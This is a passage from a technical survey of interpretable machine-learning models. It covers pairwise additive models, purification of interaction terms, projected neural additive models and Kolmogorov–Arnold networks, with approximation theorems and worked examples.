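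The relatives of this model differ mainly in how they pick pairs. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) uses a small neural network for each curve and each surface. It keeps the FAST ranking but considers a pair only if at least one of its inputs already has a curve in the model. This "heredity" rule shortens the search, and dropping it made no significant difference to accuracy in the paper's tests. But the rule would exclude a balanced XOR, because neither input has any effect alone. GAMI-Net also removes terms that contribute little. In a simulation with 100 inputs, only six of which mattered, it kept six curves and two surfaces, all correct. An explainable boosting machine kept all 100 curves and the 20 surfaces it was set to fit, and irrelevant terms accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in its output.

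*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) selects pairs of inputs during training instead of screening them in a separate step. Its NODE-GA2M model consists of decision trees that can be trained by gradient descent. Each tree starts with soft weights on many inputs, and training sharpens the weights until at most two inputs remain.

How much pairs help varies widely between datasets. Adding pairs allowed Lou and colleagues to cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a particle physics task. When Chang and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., adding pairs cut the typical error from about 100 bicycles to 50. The heat map for hour and working day shows much of the reason. Rentals peak around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, but between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. on other days, so a single curve for the hour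 has to average the two patterns.

The pairs also changed the single-input curves. Without them, the temperature curve rose as the temperature fell below about 11°C, as if people preferred cycling in the cold. Adding the pairs removed this implausible rise.

### Why three-way products stay out of reach

The unrestricted version of the same model had an error of 36 on the bicycle data, so pairs did not capture everything. Some functions need three inputs at once. The simplest is x₁x₂x₃, which cannot be written as a sum of functions of pairs. We can show this by extending the mixed difference to three inputs. We give each of the eight corners of a box a plus or minus sign, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners, and add up the signed values of the function. A function of x₁ and x₂ has the same value at the top and bottom of the box, so its contributions cancel, and the same happens for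 every other pair. For x₁x₂x₃ the result is (a − a′)(b − b′)(c − c′), which is not zero.

If three inputs are each 0 or 1 and all eight combinations are equally common, the best pairwise model of their product is off by 1/8 on each combination. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead, the product is a three-way parity, and the best pairwise model is a constant. As with two inputs, a logarithmic link would help only if all inputs were positive.

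Adding functions of three inputs would solve this, but 100 inputs form 161,700 possible triples, and a surface over three inputs does not fit on a flat plot. Yang and colleagues stop at pairs partly for this reason and partly because they believe higher-order interactions are usually rarer.

### Purification

Fitted pair functions bring back the ambiguity that the functional ANOVA resolves, because the same predictions can come from many combinations of curves and surfaces. Here are two models of the house prices, followed by the version that purification produces from either of them:

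| Term | Model A | Model B | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 | 400 | 275 |
| Small / large | 0 / 50 | −150 / 0 | −50 / 50 |
| Edge / centre | 0 / 50 | −150 / 0 | −50 / 50 |
| Pair: small, edge | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Pair: small, centre | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Pair: large, edge | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Pair: large, centre | 100 | 0 | 25 |

Models A and B predict the same four prices, but an analyst who looks only at the size curve would conclude that a large house costs 50 more according to model A and 150 more according to model B.

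Purification, which Lengerich and colleagues developed for models made of steps, such as boosted trees, moves everything that depends on one input out of the pair term. In model A, with all four houses equally common, it works as follows:

1. Average the pair term over location. The average is 0 for small houses and 50 for large ones. Subtract these averages from the pair term and add them to the size curve, which becomes 0 and 100. The pair term is now 0 and 0 for small houses, and −50 and 50 for large ones.
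2. Average what remains over size. The average is −25 at the edge and 25 in the centre. Move these values to the location curve, which becomes −25 and 75. The pair term is now 25, −25, −25 and 25.
3. Move the average of each curve, 50 for size and 25 for location, to the constant.

Each step subtracts an amount from one term and adds the same amount to another, so the predictions don't change. The result is the functional ANOVA of the prices, so the constant and the purified curves form the best additive model, and the pair term contains that model's errors of 25.

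The averages must be weighted by how common each kind of house is. If 90% of both small and large houses were at the edge of town, the purified premium for a large house would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 60 instead of 100. When size and location are correlated, correcting the averages over one input can make those over the other wrong again, so the algorithm repeats the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move at least halves with each pass.

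Purification can change a plot a great deal. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification but not after. Fitting the curves first, as GA2M does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because purification moved noise that had been hidden in the pair terms into the curves.

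The same ambiguity can mislead researchers who simulate data. Lengerich and colleagues reexamined a study that had found that random forests, which average many decision trees, were poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. The study labelled one simulated outcome, essentially x₁x₂, "interaction only" and another, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, "synergistic". After purification, both outcomes have the same interaction, and both have single-input effects, which are three times as strong in the "synergistic" outcome. Lengerich and colleagues concluded that the forests had found interactions more readily when the inputs also had strong effects of their own.

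GAMI-Net deals with the ambiguity during training by adding a penalty that grows as a surface becomes more correlated with the curve of one of its inputs.

### From projection pursuit to projected additive models

The product of two inputs is additive in their sum and difference, as the change of coordinates showed, so a model that can mix its inputs needs no pair function for it:

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

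Each square is a ridge function, meaning a single-variable function of a weighted sum of inputs. Its graph has the same height at all points with the same weighted sum, like a long ridge.

Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, showed how to find suitable weighted sums from data. Their method searches for the weighted sum along which a smooth curve explains the most remaining variance. It adds that curve to the model, subtracts it from the data and searches again, stopping when a new curve explains too little. Backfitting readjusts the earlier curves along the way. On 200 noisy observations of x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the method found directions very close to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The two curves were parabolas, one opening upwards and one downwards, as in the identity.

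A dense network with one hidden layer is also a sum of ridge functions, since each unit applies σ to a weighted sum. But σ has a fixed shape, whereas projection pursuit fits a new curve for each weighted sum. Projection pursuit therefore needs only two terms to represent the product, while a ReLU network needs many units to approximate the two parabolas.

*Classification and Multiple Regression Through Projection Pursuit* (Friedman, 1985) extended the method to several outputs. Later "explainable neural networks" used gradient descent to fit all the weighted sums and curves together, instead of searching for them one at a time. Yang and colleagues returned to the original inputs for GAMI-Net because it is usually hard to explain what a weighted sum of inputs means in practice.

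Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, return to weighted sums and supply a theory for them. A projected neural additive model is a NAM whose inputs are M learned weighted sums, or projections, of the N original inputs:

F(x) = c + Σᵢ gᵢ(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼxⱼ), with i from 1 to M and j from 1 to N.

Training adjusts the weights T and the small networks g together. If T passes each input through unchanged, the model is an ordinary NAM.

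### The approximation theorem and its price

Phan and colleagues prove that projected models, like dense networks, are universal approximators. With enough projections, a projected model can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any tolerance ε.

By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial stays within ε/2 of the target function. The main step of the proof is to write this polynomial exactly as a sum of ridge functions. For a single term x₁ᵖx₂^q, the proof expands (x₁ + cᵢx₂)^(p+q) for p + q + 1 different numbers cᵢ. Every expansion contains the same products of x₁ and x₂ but with different coefficients, so a weighted sum of the expansions can cancel every product except the desired one. The weights are the solution to a system of linear equations, which exists whenever the cᵢ are all different. The same argument extends to more inputs, one at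 a time. Finally, a small network approximates each of the M single-variable polynomials with an error below ε/(2M), so these errors add up to less than ε/2.

The three-way product that defeats every pairwise model needs only four projections:

24x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³.

Other functions need far more projections. For functions with s continuous derivatives, Phan and colleagues prove that the largest error of the best model with M projections is at most a constant times M^(−s/(N−1)). This rate holds because a polynomial of degree P can approximate such a function with an error of order P^(−s), and (P + 1)^(N−1) projections are enough to write any polynomial of that degree exactly. Maiorov proved in 1999 that no sum of ridge functions can achieve a better rate for such functions in general.

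With N = 3 and s = 2, the bound shrinks like 1/M, so ten times as many projections reduce it to a tenth. With N = 10, it shrinks like M^(−2/9), and the same improvement takes 10^4.5, or about 31,600, times as many. A model that started with 8 projections would need about 250,000. Smoother functions are cheaper:

| Continuous derivatives (s) | Factor for N = 3 | Factor for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000,000 |
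| 2 | 10 | 31,600 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 178 |

Each factor is how many times larger M must be to cut the error bound to a tenth. This growth is an example of the curse of dimensionality, in which the required parameters or data increase exponentially with the number of inputs. The curse also affects dense networks. Phan and colleagues calculate that a projected model needs on the order of ε^(−N/s) parameters in total, which matches the best known result for dense networks.

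These are worst cases. For example, (x₁ + … + x₁₀)² has ten inputs but needs only one projection. The count of (P + 1)^(N−1) is also often higher than necessary. For polynomials of degree 4 in ten inputs, it gives 1,953,125, but a different argument in the same paper shows that 1,001 are enough.

### What training finds

Like the theorem for dense networks, this one does not cover training, so Phan and colleagues also ran experiments. In the largest, which used 243,746 mathematical knots, models predicted a knot's signature, an even whole number, from 17 geometric measurements. When the models predicted the signature as a single number, a NAM was right for 65.0% of test knots, a projected model with 8 projections for 91.5% and a dense network for 94.7%.

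When they treated the 14 possible signatures as separate classes, the NAM reached 92.4%, close to the dense network's 95.8%. The NAM probably improved because a classifier computes one additive score for each class and picks the highest, which is a more flexible rule than one sum. With 64 projections, the projected model matched the dense network at 95.9%, but it had about 790,000 parameters, compared with the dense network's 12,000.

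The benefit came from learning the weights in the weighted sums. With 17 projections, learned weights gave 95.3%, while fixed random weights gave 88.8%, which was worse than the NAM.

On a small dataset, a more flexible model did not always do better. Phan and colleagues used 96 points from a simulation of fracture in a ceramic, with three inputs. A projected model with three projections can represent everything that a NAM can, but its average test error was about three times as large. The projected models did better than the NAM only with 16 or more projections. Since the three-projection model could represent the NAM's function, its higher error must come from training or from generalising to new points.

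### What a reader keeps

A heat map shows two inputs that the reader already knows. But to see the full effect of one input, the reader has to combine its curve with the heat map of every pair that includes it. With the 11 inputs of the bicycle data, that can mean one curve and ten heat maps.

A projected model may have only a few curves, but the horizontal axis of each is a weighted sum of inputs. Sometimes this sum is easy to interpret. When Friedman and Stuetzle analysed air pollution in San Jose, the most important direction was temperature minus wind speed, both on standardised scales. Pollution was flat at low values and rose steadily at high ones, which correspond to hot, still weather. A curve over 0.7 times floor area minus 0.4 times age plus 0.2 times distance from the centre would be much harder to interpret, because a house could have a higher sum by being larger, newer or further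 out, and the curve would not show which.

The mixtures are not unique either. For any nonzero c,

x₁x₂ = (cx₁ + x₂/(4c))² − (cx₁ − x₂/(4c))².

Setting c = 1/2 gives the earlier identity, and other values of c give different mixtures for the same function. Phan and colleagues point out that training therefore has many correct solutions to find. The weights a reader sees in a mixture may also be partly arbitrary as a result.

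Phan and colleagues offer three remedies. The first is a set of penalties that push small weights to zero and favour projections that use a single input, so that the model mixes inputs only where this clearly improves the fit. In the single-number knot task, however, a mild setting of these penalties reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 85.5%, and a setting ten times as strong reduced it to 69.9%.

They also rank the inputs by the average absolute size of their weights in T. In the classification task, the same two measurements came first and second in all ten training runs. Removing the top one cut accuracy from 93.6% to 30.9%, while removing the bottom three made no difference. The ranking shows which inputs matter, but not whether increasing an input raises or lowers the prediction. It is also less reliable without the penalties.

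Finally, Phan and colleagues replaced each learned curve with a formula. Searching for a formula in one variable is much easier than searching for one in 17, and a minute per curve was enough. The resulting formulas for the knot signature had between 31 and 52 constants and were correct for 76% to 81% of test knots. An earlier formula, which mathematicians wrote by hand after studying a trained network, has three constants and was correct for 74.5% on the same test. That formula is a ratio, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that sums of single-variable functions cannot express division compactly.

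They also say that their model does not explain individual predictions in terms of the original inputs, and that it can take about M times as long to train as a comparable dense network. They recommend pairwise models when a few interactions between known inputs dominate, and projections when interactions involve many inputs or when nobody knows in advance which inputs interact.

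## Networks that nest single-variable functions

A projected model forms weighted sums of the inputs and then applies a single-variable function to each sum. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) also apply a single-variable function to each input before summing. They then apply new functions to the sums, and can repeat this several times. They are named after a 1957 theorem that two rounds of applying functions and adding the results are enough to represent any continuous function exactly.

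### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

The theorem grew out of the thirteenth of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed at the turn of the twentieth century. Hilbert conjectured that adding and nesting functions of two variables cannot produce every continuous function of three. Vladimir Arnold refuted this in 1957, and in the same year Andrey Kolmogorov proved that functions of one variable are enough. For any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1,

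f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p)), with q from 1 to 2d + 1 and p from 1 to d.

Each inner function φ and each outer function Φ is continuous and takes a single number. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions and five outer ones. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that the inner functions can be the same for every f, so only the outer functions depend on f. *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) quotes a later version by Braun that needs only one inner and one outer function, which the formula reuses with different shifts and scales.

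This is consistent with the limits of additive models. Each inner sum is additive, so its mixed differences are all zero, but the outer function acts on the whole sum and can introduce nonzero ones. For example, squaring the sum x + y gives a mixed difference of 2(a − a′)(b − b′), so the effect of increasing x depends on y.

One outer function is enough to price the four houses. With s = 1 for a large house and t = 1 for the centre, the sum s + t is 0, 1, 1 or 2, and an outer function with Φ(0) = 200, Φ(1) = 250 and Φ(2) = 400 gives all four prices. An additive model with a link function also applies one function to a sum, but the modeller chooses that function in advance, and it is normally increasing. In the theorem, f is a sum of 2d + 1 such terms, and each outer function can take whatever shape f requires.

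### Multiplication from squares

The product of two inputs, which no additive model can represent, follows from the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²).

A network with two hidden nodes can compute the product xy. The first node adds x and y, and the second adds x² and y². The output node adds half the square of the first sum to −1/2 times the second sum. For x = 3 and y = 4, the hidden nodes hold 7 and 25, and the output is 49/2 − 25/2 = 12. Every function in this network has one input, and the only operation that combines numbers is addition.

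Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced KANs in their present form in *KAN*, and found this solution by training. They started with five hidden nodes and removed those that contributed little. Two remained, with straight lines and parabolas on their connections. For the ratio of two positive numbers, one hidden node remained, and the network computed exp(log x − log y).

Another example from Liu and colleagues is the relativistic addition of velocities, where u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). They first designed a five-layer network by hand, with separate layers for the product, the reciprocal and the final multiplication, but training produced a network with only two layers. They realised afterwards that two layers are enough because of a quantity physicists call rapidity, which is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of a velocity. The rapidities of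 u and v add, and the hyperbolic tangent of their sum is the combined velocity.

### The dispute over irregular functions

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed Kolmogorov's theorem as a way to understand neural networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, answered that the theorem is irrelevant to such networks. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, summarises their objections, which are that the inner functions are extremely irregular and that the outer functions depend on f in a way no fixed formula with adjustable parameters can capture.

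A simplified construction by Schmidt-Hieber, which does not require the functions to be continuous, shows where such irregularity comes from. Take x = 0.27 and y = 0.58. The inner functions spread out the decimal digits, giving 0.207 and 0.0508. In the sum, 0.2578, the first and third digits belong to x and the second and fourth to y, so a single outer function can recover both inputs and return f(x, y). But the sum 0.49999999 represents x = 0.4999 and y = 0.9999, while the sum 0.5 represents x = 0.5 and y = 0. Even for the simple function f(x, y) = y, the outer function has to fall from 0.9999 to 0 between these two nearly equal sums.

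Kolmogorov's own functions have no jumps, but the inner ones are fractal. Kurkova describes each one as the limit of a staircase whose steps are repeatedly replaced with smaller steps. The limit rises everywhere and has new detail at every scale, so a smooth curve with a few adjustable parameters cannot match it.

Kurkova replied that neural networks only need to approximate f, so the construction can stop after finitely many rounds. Each inner function is then an ordinary staircase function, which a sum of S-shaped units can approximate as closely as desired. The points whose coordinates all lie on flat steps form small boxes, and the inner sum sends each box to its own small interval. On that interval, the outer function only has to return the value of f at some point in the box.

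The formula has 2d + 1 terms because points between the steps belong to no box. Each term uses a copy of the staircases, shifted so that each coordinate of a point falls between steps in at most one copy. A point with d coordinates therefore lies outside every box in at most d copies and inside a box in at least d + 1, a majority.

This shows that such networks exist, but they are enormous. Kurkova's estimate for the second hidden layer is m²(m + 1)^d units, where m depends on the required accuracy and on how quickly f changes. For m = 25, that is about 11 million units for three inputs and 9 × 10¹⁶ for ten. Schmidt-Hieber points out that the network needs more than m^(d+4) weights, while standard approximation methods achieve the same accuracy with about m^d parameters.

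Schmidt-Hieber also made the outer function partly smoother. If the codes use only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3, there are gaps between them, and nearby codes always come from nearby inputs. The outer function then inherits some smoothness from f, but less as the number of inputs, d, grows, so the difficulty of handling many inputs remains as roughness in this one function. If f changes at most in proportion to the distance between two inputs, the outer function changes by at most a constant times the 0.63/d power of the distance between their codes. With ten inputs, the bound allows two codes that differ by a millionth to have outputs that differ by as much as 0.42 times that constant.

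Liu and colleagues gave a different answer. They accept that the two-layer formula may require functions that are impossible to learn, but nothing forces a network to have two layers or exactly 2d + 1 hidden nodes. They also expect most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and to consist of simple steps that each involve few variables. Their example is

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)).

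Three layers can compute this function with smooth functions: squares in the first, sines in the second and an exponential in the third. A smooth two-layer version may not exist. In *KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a two-layer KAN with nine hidden nodes, trained on a close relative of this function, did much worse than a three-layer KAN with four. The paper's argument for depth concerns typical functions, though, and no theorem guarantees that extra layers will make a given function's representation smooth.

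### How a KAN is built and trained

In a dense network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each node applies a fixed activation function. In a KAN, each connection carries a learned function, and each node only adds:

value of node j = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(value of node i in the previous layer).

A list of layer sizes gives the network's shape. The multiplication network, for instance, has shape [2, 2, 1], for two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. Liu and colleagues write the function on each connection as

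φ(z) = w_b · z/(1 + e^(−z)) + w_s · Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(z).

The first term, the base function, is SiLU, a fixed smooth curve that looks like a rounded ReLU. The second is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, one on each of G intervals, where G is the grid size. Training adjusts the heights cᵢ of fixed bumps Bᵢ. Each bump is nonzero on only a few neighbouring intervals, so changing its height alters the curve only locally. With pieces of degree k, usually 3, the spline has G + k coefficients.

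A KAN therefore has more parameters than a dense network of the same shape. A KAN of shape [2, 5, 1] has 15 connections, so with G = 3 and k = 3 it has 90 spline coefficients, plus the factors w_b and w_s. A dense network of the same shape has 21 parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs usually make up for this by needing fewer nodes.

Training uses gradients, as in a dense network. The splines start close to zero, so at first the base functions contribute most of the output. Each spline covers only a bounded interval, and the values at the hidden nodes can leave that interval as they shift during training. The software therefore moves each grid from time to time to match the values its connection currently receives.

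Splines also allow a KAN to grow without retraining from scratch. In grid extension, the modeller trains with a coarse grid, fits a finer spline to each learned curve by least squares, and continues training. Liu and colleagues fitted exp(sin(πx) + y²) this way, using 1,000 training points and a [2, 5, 1] network. The training error fell sharply after nearly every refinement. The error on new points fell until the grid had about 50 intervals and then rose, close to where they expected the number of parameters to match the number of data points. A [2, 1, 1] network, which matches the formula's structure exactly, reached an even lower error on new points.

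An analyst with real data does not know the right shape, so Liu and colleagues start with a network that is too large and shrink it:

1. Training adds a penalty on the average size of each connection's function, and a second penalty, based on entropy, that favours a few large functions over many small ones.
2. Pruning removes a hidden node if its largest incoming or largest outgoing function has an average size below a threshold, 0.01 by default.
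3. Symbolic fitting replaces a learned curve with a known function h, such as a sine or logarithm, in the form c·h(az + b) + e. A search finds a and b, and linear regression finds c and e.
4. Further training adjusts only these remaining constants.

For exp(sin(πx) + y²), the penalties made four of the five hidden nodes useless. After pruning, the three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential, and the last step recovered the formula to machine precision.

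A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model, since its single node adds one curve per input. Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, write it, without the base function, as

F(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ cⱼᵢBᵢ(xⱼ).

Because the coefficients enter linearly, fitting them by least squares is a standard problem with no local minima worse than the global one. The height of each curve is again ambiguous, because every spline can represent a constant. Adding a second layer with one connection, which makes the shape [d, 1, 1], gives an additive model that learns its outer function instead of using a fixed link. A KAN needs two or more hidden nodes to combine several different sums.

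### What the approximation theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about how quickly a KAN improves as its grid gets finer. Suppose that f equals some nested combination of single-variable functions, each of which has k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then there is a constant C such that for every grid size G, some spline KAN of the same shape satisfies

|f(x) − KAN(x)| ≤ C · G^(−(k+1)) at every point x.

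For cubic splines, the error bound falls as G⁻⁴ whatever the number of inputs, so doubling the grid size G divides the bound by 16. Cutting it to a tenth takes a grid 1.8 times as fine. For a projected model with ten inputs and a target with two derivatives, the same reduction takes about 31,600 times as many projections.

The proof replaces the exact functions with splines one layer at a time. A classical result gives a spline error of order G^(−(k+1)) for any single curve with enough derivatives. Each replacement changes the output by at most a constant times G^(−(k+1)), because the later layers are smooth and can amplify an error only by a bounded factor. Adding these changes over all layers gives the bound.

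The difficulty of handling many inputs remains in the approximation theorem's smoothness assumption and its constant C. Kolmogorov's theorem gives every continuous function a nested representation, but it does not guarantee that the functions in it have derivatives. C depends on the representation, and Liu and colleagues leave open how it grows with the number of inputs. It can grow very fast. For example, if a connection carries sin(Kz), the error of a cubic spline with G grid intervals is proportional to (K/G)⁴. If the representation needs K to double with each extra input, G must also double to keep the error the same, even though the exponent in the approximation theorem does not change.

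The theorem does not describe training either. In the [2, 1, 1] example, the root-mean-square error fell roughly as G⁻³ instead of the predicted G⁻⁴. A few points, probably near the edges of the domain, had much larger errors than the rest, and the median error fell at a rate closer to the predicted one. At G = 1,000, the optimiser stopped making progress.

### Rewriting KANs as dense networks and back

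Both kinds of network can approximate any continuous function, but they differ in how large they must be to do so. Wang and colleagues compare their sizes by converting one kind into the other exactly. Their dense networks use the activation max{0, z}^k, which is the ordinary ReLU when k = 1 and its cube when k = 3.

On any bounded region, a dense network of width W and depth L can be converted to a KAN with the same width, at most twice the depth, and grid size 2. The KAN uses one layer for the weighted sums and another for the activations. Multiplying by a weight is a linear function, and the activation consists of two polynomial pieces that meet at zero, so a spline with two intervals can represent either. For ordinary ReLU networks, the KAN has at most about six times as many parameters.

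Converting a KAN into a dense network increases its size more than the reverse conversion does. A dense network can build any spline from shifted copies of max{0, z}^k, with one unit for each point where two pieces meet. Wang and colleagues' construction turns a KAN of width W into a dense network of width (G + 2k + 1)W² and at most twice the depth. For W = 10, G = 20 and k = 3, each hidden layer of the KAN has 2,300 spline coefficients. The dense version has layers of 2,700 units, and a full weight matrix between two such layers has about 7.3 million entries.

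In general, the parameter count rises from the order of GW²L to the order of G²W⁴L. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase by a factor of the grid size, which is true only for a fixed width. Wang and colleagues do not know whether a more efficient deep construction exists. Most of the dense weights are zero, because a unit that belongs to one connection takes no input from the others. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a conversion to a related kind of network that preserves the number of parameters if only nonzero ones are counted.

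The exact conversion works only for KANs without the SiLU term, because a network made of polynomial pieces can approximate SiLU as closely as desired but cannot reproduce it exactly. Wang and colleagues conclude that KANs and dense networks represent similar classes of functions and differ mainly in how they train.

### A lower bound for smooth functions

Because the conversion is efficient, the approximation rates of dense networks also hold for KANs. For functions of d inputs with s derivatives, Wang and colleagues obtain KANs with P parameters and an error of order P^(−2s/d). When d is large, this bound falls slowly as P grows, but an upper bound cannot show that the dependence on d is unavoidable. Ni and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that the number of coefficients must grow exponentially with d once the required error is small enough, although it does not rule out a faster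 rate than P^(−2s/d).

Their target class contains all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. Consider any spline KAN, of any depth, that can approximate every function in this class to within ε by adjusting its parameters. The number of its coefficients must satisfy

P ≥ c · (ε₀/ε)^(d/(4s)),

where ε₀ depends only on s, and c only on the degree of the splines. For s = 2 and an error 100 times smaller than ε₀, the right-hand side is c · 10^(d/4), so every four extra inputs multiply it by ten. The proof has three steps.

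Ni and colleagues use Wang and colleagues' construction to convert the KAN into a dense network that represents the same functions. They show that a KAN with P coefficients becomes a dense network with at most a constant times P² parameters, counting all weights, including zeros.

To bound the dense network, we place r points along each axis of the cube, which gives r^d points in total, and put a narrow bump of height 3ε or zero at each. Narrow bumps have large derivatives unless they are low, and a height of 3ε keeps the function in the class for r up to order ε^(−1/s). Each of the 2^(r^d) patterns of present and absent bumps is then a function that the network must approximate. If it does so to within ε, its output is at least 2ε at points with a bump and at most ε at points without one, so a threshold of 1.5ε recovers the pattern.

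The network can therefore sort the r^d points into two groups in every possible way. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers, a standard measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of points for which it can do this. For a network with W parameters and an activation made of polynomial pieces, the VC dimension is at most a constant times W², so W² must be at least on the order of r^d. With ten positions per axis, there are 100 points for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs.

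The second step gives W ≥ constant · (ε₀/ε)^(d/(2s)). Since W is at most a constant times P², the KAN must satisfy P ≥ constant · (ε₀/ε)^(d/(4s)).

The exact exponent remains unknown. Wang and colleagues' construction needs about ε^(−d/(2s)) coefficients, while the lower bound is ε^(−d/(4s)). The gap arises because the conversion squares the parameter count. Ni and colleagues raise the lower bound to ε^(−d/(2s)), up to logarithmic factors, when the depth grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Their theorem allows each connection to have its own grid, but it does not cover KANs with the SiLU term, with nodes that multiply, or with functions other than splines.

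### Do KANs beat the curse of dimensionality?

Liu and colleagues concluded from their approximation theorem that KANs avoid the curse of dimensionality. The lower bound is consistent with the theorem because the two results concern different functions. A pattern of bumps can be arbitrary at every grid point, so it may not have a simple nested form. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that no method can avoid the curse for all smooth functions. Their claim therefore depends on whether the functions people want to learn have smooth nested representations, with constants that stay moderate as the number of inputs grows.

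Liu and colleagues trained KANs on 15 special functions, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals, for which they knew no nested representation. Small KANs reached errors below 0.01 on all of them, and the best KAN was more accurate than the best dense network every time. This supports the idea that useful functions often have compact nested forms, at least approximately. But all 15 functions have two inputs, so the experiment did not test what happens as the number of inputs grows. On a collection of physics equations with two to six inputs, KANs and dense networks did about equally well on average.

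Only one of their scaling tests has many inputs. The target is

exp((1/100) · Σᵢ sin²(πxᵢ/2)), with i from 1 to 100.

This function is the exponential of an additive function of 100 inputs, so an additive model with a logarithmic link represents it exactly. The KAN did far better on it than the dense networks, but the example tests whether a model can find 100 separate curves, since taking the logarithm removes every interaction between the inputs.

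Liu and colleagues point out that the scaling tests also used KANs with a shape known to fit the formula. When the shape is unknown, they use sparsity penalties and pruning, which often produced smaller networks than the ones they had designed by hand. The approximation theorem does not help find a suitable shape.

The weakest part of Liu and colleagues' case is their argument that KANs exploit the low-dimensional structure of a function while dense networks do not. Ni and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and Qianli Liao on functions computed by a binary tree in which each step combines two numbers. To approximate such a function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a network whose connections match the tree needs only about (d − 1)·ε^(−2/s) units, where s is the number of derivatives each step has. For ten inputs, s = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 900 units,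 up to a constant factor. The general rate of ε^(−d/s) would give ten billion.

Liu and colleagues compare their exponent with results of this kind. For functions with four derivatives, the KAN error falls as P⁻⁴, while the error of a network matched to a tree falls as P⁻². But the faster rate applies to a narrower class of functions, because their theorem requires every step except addition to involve a single variable, while the tree allows any smooth function of two variables at each step.

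Ni and colleagues then tested the claim about dense networks on four of the original scaling targets: a rapidly oscillating Bessel function, exp(sin(πx) + y²), the function of 100 inputs, and the nested function of four inputs. They built the KANs without training, by fitting a cubic spline to each single-variable function in the target's known formula and assembling the splines, with grids of 8 to 128 intervals. They converted each KAN algebraically into a dense network with cubic ReLU units that computes exactly the same function and therefore has the same error. For two of the targets, a little further training reduced the dense network's error.

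The dense networks were larger than the KANs. For the function of 100 inputs and a grid of 128 intervals, the KAN has about 13,000 coefficients, while the dense version has more than a million weights, because each unit in its first layer has a weight for every input but uses only one input. Ni and colleagues show that dense networks with cubic units can represent the same accurate solutions, but not that they can do so with as few parameters. The plateaus that Liu and colleagues saw in their dense networks therefore do not come from a general inability to represent such functions. The size, activation or training of those networks may have contributed, and Ni and colleagues examine training in separate experiments.

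In the first version of the KAN paper, a KAN with about 200 parameters predicted a knot's signature correctly in 81.6% of cases, compared with 78.0% for an earlier dense network with 300,000 parameters. Soon after the paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that a dense network with only 60 parameters reached 80%. Liu and colleagues added this result to their paper and took it as a sign that many scientific problems need less computation than people assume, with either kind of network. Phan and colleagues later reached 95.8% with a dense network, which confirms that the 300,000-parameter network was a weak baseline. The KAN had a single hidden node. It added up 17 curves, one for each measurement, and applied a separate outer function to the sum for each of the 14 possible signatures.

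In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Liu and colleagues limit their claim of better accuracy and interpretability to small-scale scientific tasks. They still say that KANs have faster scaling laws than dense networks, both in theory and in experiments, and acknowledge that KANs are slow to train. In their 2024 experiments, training a KAN typically took ten times as long as training a dense network.

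## Why some functions are hard to learn from data

By converting KANs algebraically, Ni and colleagues showed that a dense network can contain the same accurate solution as a KAN. Training still has to find such a solution from examples. A function can be hard to learn for at least four reasons, which often occur separately:

| Source of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| High interaction order | x₁x₂x₃, which no sum of functions of pairs can represent |
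| Rapid variation | sin(200x), which has a single input |
| Many inputs | a house price that is an unknown smooth function of ten measurements |
| Weak signal for gradient descent | the parity of 10 bits hidden among 30 |

The product x₁x₂x₃ is smooth and has few inputs, so a flexible model can learn it from little data. The function sin(200x) has no interactions, so an additive model can represent it exactly. A smooth function of ten inputs may need an enormous number of examples, whatever the training method. Parity needs few examples, but gradient descent makes almost no progress on it.

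### How many examples a smooth function needs

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that if all we know about the target is that it has d inputs and p derivatives, the mean squared error of the best possible method falls at the rate n^(−2p/(2p+d)), where n is the number of examples.

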